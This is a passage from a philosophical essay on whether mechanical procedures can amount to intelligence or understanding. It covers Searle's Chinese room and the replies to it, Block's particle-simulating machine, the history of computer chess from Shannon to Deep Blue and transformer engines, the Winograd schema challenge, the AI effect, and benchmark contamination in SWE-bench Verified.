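The most common reply, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that he is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer. On this view, the whole system understands Chinese, and it also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle answers by imagining that he memorises everything, does the calculations in his head and leaves the room. The whole system is now part of him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese, so he concludes that the system doesn't either.

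That last step is weaker than it looks, because a part of a person can do things that the person can't. In an example discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland says that catching a cricket ball depends on modules in the person's brain that solve tensor equations, even if that person can't solve them. David Cole imagines people outside the room asking, in Chinese, how tall the speaker is or what the speaker ate for breakfast. The answers wouldn't describe Searle. The same program might also answer questions in Korean as someone with different memories who denies knowing any Chinese. If running the program produces a mind, that mind isn't Searle's, so his failure to understand Chinese is poor evidence about whether that mind understands it.

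Searle anticipated the idea of a second system in his head. He says it is not even remotely like the system that understands English, because it knows only that "squoggle squoggle" follows "squiggle squiggle". He argues that the only reason to credit it with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. He adds that if input, output and a program in between were enough, his stomach would understand things too. He is right that the systems reply doesn't prove that the system understands, but the man's own report isn't enough to prove, as Searle set out to do, that it doesn't.

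Other critics grant that a program shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is, and propose to put it in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle says that this robot reply already concedes that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some he hands back move the limbs, but he doesn't know this and learns nothing from it. Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a man shuffling paper is the wrong kind of connection between a symbol and a hamburger, and that another kind might work. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues, against both sides, that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's words to be about the world, and that language models can have the right connections without one.

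### What Searle denies and what he allows

Searle denies that running a program is enough for intentionality, the property of being about something, which he thinks understanding requires. He puts no limit on how well a program could perform. In his story the Chinese answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's, and he says he would find it irresistible to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved like a person, until he learned how it worked. He also does not restrict thinking to living things. He holds that brains are machines, that an artificial machine with the same causal powers would think, and that it is up to science to find out which materials have those powers.

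Searle's argument therefore gives no reason to doubt that AGI in the performance sense is feasible. His story even assumes that somebody has written a program that converses as well as a person. The argument does count against one method of building AGI in the mechanism sense. If a process must include intentionality to count as intelligence, then no machine could be AGI in this sense just by running a program, though a machine built to share the brain's causal powers still could be.

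Someone can even believe that machines could have minds while doubting that such machines are feasible, or the reverse. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote in 1987 that programming is "precisely what could give something a mind", but he thought it unlikely that anything except an organic brain could run the right programs. Searle denied that programs could give anything a mind, but he readily imagined a program that spoke flawless Chinese.

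Searle's example also supports premise 1 less than it appears to. Native speakers would pass any test of understanding that uses altered cases, and Searle stipulates that nobody can tell the room's answers from theirs, so the room would pass too. If Searle is right, the room shows that something can do flawless work without its symbols meaning anything to it. But premise 1 needs an example of flawless work without intelligence, and the room is one only if a system's symbols must mean something to it for it to be intelligent.

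### Neurons don't understand anything either

A neuron receives chemical signals and passes signals on without understanding English. If a process couldn't understand unless its steps did, people would understand nothing. Paul and Patricia Churchland make this point against Searle. Ray Kurzweil says the Chinese room argument could also be used to show that human brains can't understand, since they work by changing the concentrations of neurotransmitters, which mean nothing in themselves.

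Searle agrees that a whole can have properties that its parts lack. He holds that processes in neurons cause conscious states and that these states are higher-level features of the brain. He claims that neurons have the power to cause such states and programs don't. He compares understanding to lactation and photosynthesis, and says nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk or one of a rainstorm to leave people drenched. A program is only a pattern, and almost anything can carry it out. Joseph Weizenbaum had shown how to make a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, and Searle thinks these are the wrong kind of stuff to have thoughts.

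Searle's critics answer that a running program, unlike one on a shelf, is a physical process with causes and effects. David Chalmers parodies Searle's argument by applying it to cakes. Recipes are purely formal and form isn't enough for crumbliness, so nobody could make a crumbly cake by following a recipe. Searle's comparison with rain also assumes what he needs to prove. A simulated storm produces no water, but a simulated chess player produces real moves, and a simulated mathematician would produce real proofs. Searle doesn't say which causal powers matter, so it is hard to tell whether simulating understanding would produce real understanding.

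Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing someone's brain cells, one after another, with chips that have exactly the same inputs and outputs. The person would go on speaking just as before, but Pylyshyn suggests that on Searle's view they would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Searle could accept this result, so it doesn't refute him. But it does show that whatever the person lost would make no difference to anything they said or did, so the lack of it in a computer couldn't explain why the computer failed at a task.

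The feeling that the room obviously contains no understanding may also come from picturing something far too small and slow. The Churchlands compare it to somebody waving a magnet in a dark room. A moving magnet produces electromagnetic waves, but no hand can move fast enough to make the room visibly brighter, so the darkness doesn't refute the theory that light consists of such waves. The language model LLaMa-3.1-405B needs roughly two arithmetic operations for each of its 405 billion parameters to produce one word or piece of a word. A person in the room doing one operation a second, without sleep, would need more than 25,000 years for each. Tim Maudlin replies that slowness doesn't rule out thinking. He seems to be right, but this shows only that a slow room might understand, not that anyone's impression of it is more reliable.

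### Competence without comprehension

Dennett's account of how mindless steps could produce understanding starts from what he calls competence without comprehension. Termites build elaborate mounds though no termite has a plan of one, and natural selection produced wings without any knowledge of aerodynamics. Dennett thinks that comprehension is made of such competences and comes in degrees. To explain a capable mind, a theorist can divide it into less capable agents, divide each of those again, and continue until the jobs are so simple that a machine could do them. If the smallest parts still needed understanding, the theory would not have explained understanding, because it would have relied on it.

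This is a strong reply to the step-by-step test, because it means that any successful explanation of a mind must involve mindless steps. It doesn't show that any particular collection of competences amounts to comprehension, since a thermostat also consists of mindless parts. It implies only that finding out whether a system understands requires looking at how its parts work together.

The same point applies to the remark that a language model "only predicts the next word". Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call it the "Redescription Fallacy" to argue that a system can't model a cognitive capacity simply because its operations can be described in less abstract and more deflating terms, such as statistical calculation or linear algebra. The description may be accurate, but a novelist also only puts one word after another, and that is no reason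 to think she has no plot in mind. The critic still has to give a reason to think that operations of this kind couldn't add up to the capacity.

"Predicts the next word" is primarily a description of training, which adjusts a model's parameters so that, given a stretch of text, it assigns a higher probability to the word that actually came next. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, observe that we can infer little from this objective about how the model meets it. The model might count which words usually follow which, or it might build an internal account of what the text describes. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein likewise reject the inference that a model doesn't represent the world because it was trained to predict the next word.

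The better critics of machine understanding can accept all of this, because they don't rely on the redescription. Searle relies instead on his claim about causal powers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions. Like Searle's, their argument is about meaning and doesn't limit how well a machine can perform.

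Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, goes furthest and draws a conclusion about performance. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had blamed the mistakes of AI systems on their inability to reason about causes. Bishop thinks the problem is more basic, because machinery that merely computes "cannot understand anything at all". He asks why, seventy years after Turing's chess method, engineers had built machines that did particular clever things, such as driving a car or winning at Go, but had made almost no progress towards machines that "genuinely understand". He describes such understanding as seamlessly applying knowledge from one domain in another, and identifies it with the problem of AGI.

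Bishop's question combines whether a machine's symbols mean anything to it with whether it can use in one field what it learned in another. The first is Searle's question, and he allows that the answer might be no however well the machine performs. The second is about performance, and experiments can settle it. Since Bishop wrote, single language models have written poems, essays and computer programs and passed professional examinations. Breadth isn't quite the same as transfer, since a model may have learned each subject separately. But if a model does transfer what it knows, an argument that its symbols lack meaning can't show otherwise.

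### A machine that computes a philosopher

Near the end of his paper, Block describes a computer that is the hardest case for anyone who wants to separate processes that understand from those that don't. It starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in a philosopher's body. (Block assumes Newtonian physics for convenience.) It then calculates how the particles move when light from a screen reaches the eyes, and therefore how the fingers move on the keyboard. A robot it controlled could behave exactly as the philosopher would in any situation. Unlike the lookup-table machine, the computer doesn't need more storage for longer conversations. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so if it can converse for an hour, it may be able to converse for a decade.

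Block thinks this machine isn't intelligent. It behaves like someone doing philosophy, but it is computing trajectories. He thinks the same of two more practical versions, one that simulates the philosopher's neurons and one that applies a complete theory of the philosopher's psychology. In the second, he suggests replacing the computer with a very small person who speaks only Chinese and has a manual in Chinese describing the philosopher's mind. Somebody asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is. The small person receives a description of the sounds, works out from the manual that the philosopher would make the noise "Heraclitus", and has the robot make it, without understanding the question or the answer.

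This is nearly Searle's room, and Block can't base his argument on the small person's lack of understanding, because he was one of the first to make the systems reply to Searle. In a footnote he warns that intuitions about such creatures are easy to manipulate. William Lycan had pointed out that a visitor shrunk to the size of a molecule and standing inside someone's cortex would see only molecules bouncing about, and might find it absurd that they had anything to do with experience. Block's criterion is how a system's states cause one another. He thinks that some systems with little people inside them would be intelligent, but that this one isn't because the causal relations among its states don't mirror those among a person's mental states.

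It isn't clear that the particle machine fails this condition. In a faithful simulation, the pattern that represents one group of neurons firing causes the pattern that represents the next, and deleting the first would prevent the second. If the relations among a person's beliefs consist of relations among neurons, the simulation reproduces those too. Block can answer that these are only relations among descriptions, and that a description of a thought needn't be a thought. He admits that he has space only to sketch the argument. The part of the machine that solves the equations knows no philosophy, but the simulation's extra detail doesn't settle whether the simulated philosopher thinks, which is the same question the room raised.

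A machine that can do whatever one educated person can do is very close to AGI in the performance sense, whether or not it understands anything. Its success would also show that laws a computer can follow are enough to produce human performance, which would count against the view that this performance depends on something no computer could calculate. So even someone who accepts premises 1 and 2 for this machine would have to reject premise 3 if "AGI" means performance.

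The machine's success would be weaker evidence about what people can build with known methods. A human body contains around 7 × 10^27 atoms, nobody can measure them all, and Block concedes that perhaps no computer could handle the calculation. The machine also begins as a copy of someone who can already do philosophy, so building it wouldn't teach anyone how to make a philosopher from scratch. It would be an example of AGI in the mechanism sense only if simulated thinking is thinking.

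### Tests of how the steps fit together

If knowing that a procedure's steps are mechanical doesn't tell us whether the procedure is mindless, a better test has to look at how the procedure combines those steps. There are at least three candidates for such a test.

One approach is to ask whether the system stores its answers or generates them. Choi does this by applying his measure of intelligence density to Searle's rulebook. Someone outside the room can ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers. There are infinitely many such questions, so a finite book can't list every answer and must contain a method of multiplying. This proof assumes a conversation with no time limit. In a shorter one, only the size of the list rules it out. Somebody had to understand multiplication to write the book, but the book then yields answers its writers never considered. Choi concludes that where correct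 answers can be specified, meaning is nothing more than the right arrangement of symbols, so Searle's third premise is false in those cases. Choi leaves experience out of his argument, and Searle would probably object that he has left out meaning as well.

Generation is an easy test to pass, though, since even the domino search passes if it prints the tilings it finds. A stricter test is whether work on one case carries over to many, which is true of the colour argument but not of the search. Beckmann and Queloz base their account of understanding on this kind of unification. At the lowest of their three levels, a system has a single internal representation for the many ways of describing one thing. At the next, it connects such representations into facts and tracks how the world changes. At the highest, it replaces a collection of separate facts with a compact principle that yields them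 all.

The remaining test is whether something inside the system corresponds to the feature of the problem that makes the answer right. Block's mirroring condition is similar, but it compares the system with a human mind, and by his own account Martians with quite different mental machinery could be intelligent. Comparing the system with the problem avoids that difficulty. ELIZA fails the test because its ranking of key words corresponds to nothing about a user's father. The domino search tracks which squares each domino covers, but nothing in it corresponds to the surplus of one colour that makes every arrangement fail.

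| Case | Generates its answers | Work carries over to other cases | Steps track the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup-table machine | No | No | No |
| Domino search | Yes | No | The arrangements, but not the reason they fail |
| Colour argument | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Searle's room | Yes, for arithmetic at least | Depends on the rulebook | Depends on the rulebook |
| Particle machine | Yes | Only in the simulated brain | Only in the simulated brain |

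Two of the three results for the room depend on what the rulebook contains, and Searle says almost nothing about that. It could contain crude tricks, or it could keep track of who ordered what and whether they ate it. Either book would be equally mechanical, and the man would understand equally little of it. The particle machine gets different results at different levels of description. Its equations treat every particle alike and don't mention chessboards, but if the philosopher it simulates has grasped the colour argument, then some pattern in the simulation corresponds to the surplus of one colour and plays the same role there as the thought does in the philosopher.

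Beckmann and Queloz report that language models memorise some passages word for word and rely on shallow correlations elsewhere, but form more general mechanisms as well. They also report that the cruder methods remain after the better ones develop. A single model could therefore recite the answer for the 8 by 8 chessboard but work out the answer for strips of four squares, so "mindless" might describe the first performance but not the second.

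## Chess, and the reclassifying of tasks that machines have mastered

For much of the twentieth century, chess was the standard example of something people do by thinking, and many researchers expected a machine that played it well to be a large step towards one that could think. Hardly anyone believes that now. Several who changed their minds had already published their expectations, so chess provides an unusually good record of how people learn that a task needs no general intelligence.

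### Shannon's choice

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, observed that people generally took skilful play to require thinking. If a machine played skilfully, they would have to either admit that machines might think or narrow their definition of thinking.

Shannon ruled out two simple methods. A machine could in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game, but he estimated that there were 10^120 lines. At a million lines a second, the first move would take about 10^106 years, which is consistent with Shannon's own figure of "over 10^90". A list giving the right move for every position, the chess version of Block's machine, would need about 10^43 entries.

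Shannon's workable method combines a rough score for positions with a limited search. In his example, each side gets 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. The king counts for 200, so that nothing can outweigh losing it. A side also loses half a point for each weak pawn and gains a tenth of a point for each legal move. The score is White's total minus Black's.

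The program looks a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. It then works backwards, assuming that White always picks the move leading to the highest score and Black the move leading to the lowest. Programmers call this minimax search.

Looking three moves ahead for each side meant scoring about a billion positions, which would take more than sixteen minutes at a microsecond each. A master whom the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked to think aloud considered 44 positions. Shannon therefore wanted programs to follow only the more forceful lines, but he thought even these programs relied too much on "brute force", like a beginner with tremendous energy and no experience. He still expected computers to calculate much more than people do, rather than copy them, because computers were fast and accurate but poor at recognising things.

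### Forecasts, and a game that Dreyfus lost

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. A year later he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. They had in mind a machine that would use heuristics, or rules of thumb, to pick out a few promising moves, as they believed people do. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, quote Simon and Newell as announcing that "intuition, insight, and learning are no longer exclusive possessions of humans".

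Their program played poorly. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reported that a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves in 1960, and that five years later no program could play even amateur chess.

Dreyfus's explanation drew on one of Simon's own subjects, who, while thinking aloud over a chess position, noticed that a rook was undefended and only then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out". He argued that the player can't have found the rook by counting out unconsciously. If unconscious counting were fast and accurate, the player would have no reason to switch to slow, conscious counting, and if it were inadequate, doing it consciously would be no improvement. Dreyfus thought that counting out was enough for checkers, but that significant progress in chess would have to wait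 for computers of an entirely different sort, more like brains.

Seymour Papert replied to Dreyfus, who also taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Papert had arranged for Dreyfus to play a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt, and the program won easily. When a newsletter printed the game next to Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess, Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

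Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program was one of the significant developments that Dreyfus had ruled out. Dreyfus could say no, because the program merely played good tournament chess and didn't think like a human. But then he had given no reason to think machines couldn't reach ordinary human competence, and he had no grounds for calling people deluded for hoping they would. If he said yes, he would have to admit he had been wrong about chess and explain why anyone should trust the same kind of argument about translation or vision. Papert also complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s, without asking what a computer with a million times their capacity might do.

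Dreyfus was right that Simon's date was far too early. *AI Prediction Case Study 2* credits him with recognizing that the optimism of 1965 was misplaced, and finds this more impressive because he was an outsider to the field. But he wrongly inferred what chess requires from how people play it. Even if every master zeroes in on the undefended rook, a machine might play well without doing so, provided it can examine enough possible moves.

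### How Deep Blue chose its moves

Over the next decades, chess programs improved mainly by searching moves faster. Programmers found that programs played better when they kept the scoring simple and looked further ahead. In a playoff for the 1980 world computer championship, Belle convincingly beat Chaos, one of the few programs that still selected which moves to search. *Computer Chess and Search* calls this perhaps the best evidence up to that time that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of knowledge, and says that AI researchers were slow to accept the idea.

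IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in May 1997. According to an article by Searle in The New York Review of Books, Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, searched twelve levels deep (six moves by each side), and in some positions looked as far as forty moves ahead. IBM said that its scoring function used about 8,000 factors, compared with ten in Shannon's example.

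Speed alone wouldn't have been enough. With thirty legal moves at each level, twelve levels give 30^12 positions, which Deep Blue would have taken about 84 years to examine. Chess programs avoid most of this work by alpha-beta pruning. Once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it ignores the other replies to that move. In the best case this reduces 30^12 positions to about twice 30^6, which Deep Blue could examine in about seven seconds, and the program still picks a move as good as the full search would have found. A master never considers most moves at all, whereas the program has to find a reply that rules each one out.

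### What people said about the matches

Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes a speculation from Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book. Hofstadter thought that programs able to beat anyone at chess would be "programs of general intelligence" rather than exclusively chess programs, and that one of them might turn down a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry. He warned that his opinions might change as AI developed.

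In February 1996, Deep Blue lost a match to Kasparov, though it won the first game. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times story that ran in The Spokesman-Review soon afterward, quotes Hofstadter: "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but argued that a player can play chess without thinking deeply, just as it is possible to fly without flapping wings.

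McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, used the same comparison to support the opposite view. He wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. McDermott was comparing thinking to flying, whereas Hofstadter was comparing it to flapping. The comparison can't settle whether Deep Blue thinks, because people who use it have already decided whether "thinking" means a result or one way of getting that result.

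McDermott thought Deep Blue was a "little bit" intelligent, though not in any broad sense, since it couldn't pick up a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. But he rejected the argument that searching "blindly" showed it had no intelligence. When people told him that grandmasters don't examine 200 million positions a second, he asked how they knew. He agreed that grandmasters probably don't, but said that whatever they do would look just as blind if a computer did it. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. People call this insight because the right position "just occurs" to the grandmaster, but if a computer made the same comparisons, everybody could see how laborious they were.

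Searle said in the same newspaper story that chess is "a trivial game because there's perfect information about it", so every position has a best move. He compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator. Perfect information is a weak reason for thinking that chess needs no intelligence. Shannon had explained in 1950 that a best move always exists, but that this gives no practical way of finding it. In 1997, people learned that it was possible to build a machine that found good enough moves in a few minutes.

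### Two conclusions from one match

Hofstadter's expectation of 1979 leads to an argument with two premises:

1. Only something with general intelligence can play championship chess.
2. Deep Blue plays championship chess.

Therefore Deep Blue has general intelligence.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. After May 1997 nobody could reasonably reject the second premise, so people had to either accept that Deep Blue had general intelligence or decide that chess never required it. Logic can't settle which is right, and neither can the quality of Deep Blue's play, because both views predict that it would play well.

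Evidence from outside chess settles the question. Davis pointed out that Deep Blue couldn't answer elementary questions about its own game, such as whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one. It can't, because a diagonal move always ends on a square of the same colour. Deep Blue couldn't do anything except play chess, so it didn't have general intelligence, and the first premise is false. Few people concluded instead that Deep Blue did have general intelligence. Even Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to overtake people within decades, denied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that he had cited Deep Blue as evidence of superior intelligence.

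The main reason for believing the first premise was that every strong player so far had been a person, and people have general intelligence. But until the 1950s only people had tried to play chess, so nobody could tell from the record whether the game required general intelligence or had just never been attempted by anything without it.

This evidence leaves open the possibility that chess needs some intelligence. Davis's questions show a lack of breadth. Whether a narrow search can be slightly intelligent, as McDermott thought, depends on what counts as an intelligent process. Searle would have given the same answer whatever the machine could do, because his 1999 "Chess Room", which is the Chinese room with a rulebook for chess, applies equally to any program that plays chess, talks and writes poetry.

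### Chess without search

People who say that chess turned out to need only search are usually thinking of Deep Blue, but later systems are harder to describe this way. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) explains that AlphaZero, introduced by Google DeepMind in 2017, learned by playing millions of games against itself. Its neural network picks out promising moves and estimates who is winning, and its search concentrates on the lines the network rates highly. AlphaZero examined roughly a thousandth as many positions a second as the conventional engine it beat. Newell, Shaw and Simon had wanted a program that looked at few positions and chose them well, but AlphaZero learned to choose through training, not from rules that people wrote.

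Other networks play without search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million parameters to reproduce the evaluations of Stockfish 16, a leading engine that does search. The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but it remained weaker than Stockfish. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines another such network, BT4, from the Leela Chess Zero project. BT4 takes in the 64 squares and produces a move after a single pass through fifteen layers. It won all five games against a strong amateur rated above 2100, though a grandmaster would be a better test.

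These networks can't contain Shannon's list of positions, because a few hundred million parameters can't hold 10^43 entries. Most positions in the middle of a game have never occurred before, so the network has to apply what it learned to new cases. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives the example of a fortress, a defensive arrangement that a stronger opponent can't break through. Chess engines that rely on search are often bad at recognising fortresses, because they count an advantage in pieces that doesn't disappear however far ahead they search. The network in the example found the only move that held the draw and evaluated the position as drawn.

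"Mere search" is therefore a poor description of such a network, though search helped produce the Stockfish judgements that it condenses. The network may also do something like looking ahead inside its layers, and the absence of a separate search program does not rule this out. From the outside, though, its play resembles what Dreyfus called zeroing in, with no counting out afterwards. He had said that this would take an entirely different sort of computer, but these networks run on digital computers.

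The case against chess as a sign of general intelligence is stronger now than it was in 1997, because two very different narrow methods are each enough to play it well. Broad ability doesn't guarantee good chess either. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reported in April 2026 that no language model was known to have reached competition level by reasoning in words, although such models could do far more things than any chess engine. But calling chess networks mindless requires a new argument, because knowing how engineers trained them is not the same as knowing how they choose a move.

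### Pronouns that were supposed to need common sense

A later test, meant to avoid the mistake made with chess, uses pairs of sentences called Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Levesque proposed the schemas in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) notes that the Turing test requires a machine to lie about matters such as its height. Valid schemas are hard to write, and the original collection has only 285.

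Levesque, Davis and Leora Morgenstern wrote in 2012 that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly was very probably thinking in the full sense that people usually reserve for themselves. They also required questions that a program couldn't answer from statistics about which words go together.

Six systems entered the only contest, held in 2016. It used 60 similar pronoun problems, and the best system got 58 percent right. On the main collection, OpenAI's GPT-2 scored about 71 percent in early 2019. By the end of that year several systems had passed 90 percent, which is about how well people do.

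Davis and Morgenstern then helped to write *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), which accepts that machines have largely overcome the challenge but holds that the problem of common sense remains. It cites Elazar and colleagues, who argue that much of the success was an artefact because scoring was too lenient, some schemas still contained clues to the answer, and the models' enormous training data may have supplied some of the knowledge and reasoning that the test was supposed to measure. A model trained specially on pronouns may also have learned little else. *Experience and Prediction* (2023) reports that models which did well on the schemas struggled to find the most likely explanation for an event, which people do easily.

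So the designers decided that their test didn't require common sense after all. They had a better reason than that a machine had passed, because leftover clues violate a condition they had set at the start. Their other evidence was that language models of the time often gave nonsensical answers, but those models are now several generations old. If the test is faulty, a high score doesn't show whether a later model has common sense.

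### AI-complete tasks and the AI effect

Researchers use the term "AI-complete" for tasks that they believe only AGI could do. Fanya Montalvo coined it by analogy with NP-complete problems in computer science. A fast method for any one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in a very large class. Similarly, a machine that could do one AI-complete task could supposedly do all the others. The usual candidates include understanding language, vision, translation and driving.

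The analogy between AI-completeness and NP-completeness is weaker than the name suggests. To show that a problem is NP-complete, one must prove that every other problem in NP can be converted into it. Hardly anyone has tried to prove anything similar for tasks said to be AI-complete. It was never plausible for chess, since nobody knows how to turn a question about a short story into a chess position. Unrestricted conversation is a better candidate, because a judge can ask that question, or any other that can be put into words. This is a reason to think conversation requires broad ability, and it doesn't depend on only people having been able to do it in the past.

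The choice between the two conclusions isn't always as easy as it was with Deep Blue. Language models now translate well, but they also write programs and answer questions about law and medicine, so nobody can dismiss their translations as the work of systems that do nothing else. The models' range of abilities doesn't prove that translation needs general ability, because a narrower system might also translate well.

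The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Hofstadter's 1979 book quotes a saying he attributes to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." As with chess, reading printed text and recognising speech stopped counting as signs of intelligence, and engineers now treat both as ordinary software. When reporters asked about Deep Blue in 1996, the forecaster Paul Saffo wondered what the "new arbitrary measure" would be. He suggested filling in a tax form without getting an audit, or the game of Go, at which a program beat one of the world's best players in 2016.

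One reading of this record is that people move the goalposts to keep a special place for themselves, always finding that the latest achievement wasn't the important one. The other is that people had guessed a task needed general intelligence, and corrected the guess when somebody found a narrow way to do it. Some dismissals fit neither reading because they concern a different question. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes Hofstadter asking "so what?" about Deep Blue, but his complaint is that the machine explains nothing about how people play.

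### Telling a discovery from a moved goalpost

Both readings are true of some people, and three conditions help to tell them apart.

People should state their criterion for machine thought before a machine succeeds at the task. Hofstadter did, and he openly abandoned his criterion later. Searle had argued since 1980 that no program is enough for a mind, so he didn't change his standard when a program won at chess. Someone who first said in June 1997 that chess had never required thought might have been right, but nobody could check whether they had believed it before the machine won that May.

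Optimists can also change their standards. Newell, Shaw and Simon valued a chess machine because they expected it to choose its moves selectively, as people do. After the 1996 match, Simon admitted that he hadn't foreseen how much brute force would contribute, but he still called what Deep Blue did thinking. He argued that Deep Blue and people both combine brute force with selectivity, in different proportions. His argument may be defensible, but the success no longer had the significance he had first given it.

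As Papert pointed out to Dreyfus, people who honestly admit that they were wrong about chess have also learned that they are not very good at telling which tasks need general intelligence. They should therefore be less confident that the next task they choose needs it. This makes a machine's success at that task weaker evidence of AGI, and it equally undermines any confident claim that no narrow machine will ever do the task.

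The second condition is that people have grounds for knowing how the machine works beyond the fact that it is a machine. Deep Blue easily meets this condition, because engineers wrote its search and could describe it before the match. For the pronoun tests, researchers could check the sentences for leftover clues. The condition isn't yet met when someone calls a chess network "just pattern matching" without knowing which patterns it uses or what it does with them.

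Finally, the same standard has to apply to people. Shannon proposed to give his program a few hundred stored openings and said this was "hardly 'cheating'", since masters also play the opening from memory. Stored openings therefore can't disqualify a machine without also disqualifying grandmasters, and McDermott's 10,000 remembered positions extend this point to the rest of the game. Hofstadter's view meets the requirement if he judges both players by how they choose their moves, because he thought Kasparov chose his by deep thinking and Deep Blue did not. Davis's objection meets it more easily, since a child who has just learned the rules can work out that a bishop always stays on squares of the same colour.

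## What behaviour can show about how a task was done

IBM's engineers could describe how Deep Blue chose its moves because they had written its search. Outsiders studying a language model usually have only the questions and its answers, so they have to infer its method from these. That inference is often the only support for Premise 2, the claim that the system used a mindless procedure.

Roitblat argues that inferring general intelligence from a passed test affirms the consequent. A system could also pass by a method that works only on that test, such as having the answer key and knowing nothing else. Roitblat adds that ten different systems had scored above 85 percent on WinoGrande, a large successor to the Winograd schemas, so we can't tell from such a score which method produced it.

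The sceptic's argument has the same gap when it infers that a machine used a mindless method because one exists. A student can pass an exam by copying from a neighbour, but a teacher wouldn't fail a student just because copying is possible. The teacher needs evidence that copying would explain and knowledge wouldn't, such as the neighbour's spelling mistakes in the student's answers.

Success on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers, can't prove its cause, but it can favour one cause over another. Roitblat's conclusion that benchmarks are "of no value" for finding the cause of a success therefore seems too strong. Suppose a student who knows the subject has an 80 percent chance of passing an exam. A student who has only memorised last year's answers has a 95 percent chance if the questions are the same and a 5 percent chance if they are new. A pass on the old questions is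 almost no evidence of knowledge. A pass on new ones multiplies the odds of knowledge over memorised answers by 16, though it doesn't help rule out other ways of cheating, such as a hidden earpiece. So a test can be evidence against premise 2, but only by counting against the particular mindless procedures that would probably have failed it.

### When the answers are in the training data

For a language model, the obvious concern is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the model's training data. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI put together from twelve public software projects. For each problem, a model gets a bug report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed. The model passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. The best score had reached 80.9 percent by February 2026, when OpenAI announced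 that it would stop reporting results.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, which people sometimes confuse. The first is that many of the tests were bad. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent, the hidden tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and in another 18.8 percent they checked for features that the description had left out. These percentages describe flaws among difficult problems and do not measure contamination.

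The second reason is contamination, which the bad tests helped to expose. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors thought almost impossible to solve from the description alone. One required a new setting, "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly call for. The model wrote in its reasoning that this setting had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies for up to fifteen turns about each problem. All three reproduced the original fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a problem's identification number alone.

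Premise 2 has support for those tasks, at least if "mindless procedure" means recalling the answer. But the audit doesn't establish what share of the successes came from recall. Recall can also be partial, since a model that recalls the name of a setting still has to write code that makes the setting work.

Landgrebe and Smith use the audit against people who cite benchmark scores as evidence for AGI. They also cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination, and they conclude that contamination can rarely be ruled out. They are right that this weakens the inference from a score to a capability. But it equally weakens the inference from a score to recall, because nobody can attribute a model's success to recall without knowing whether the problem was in its training data.

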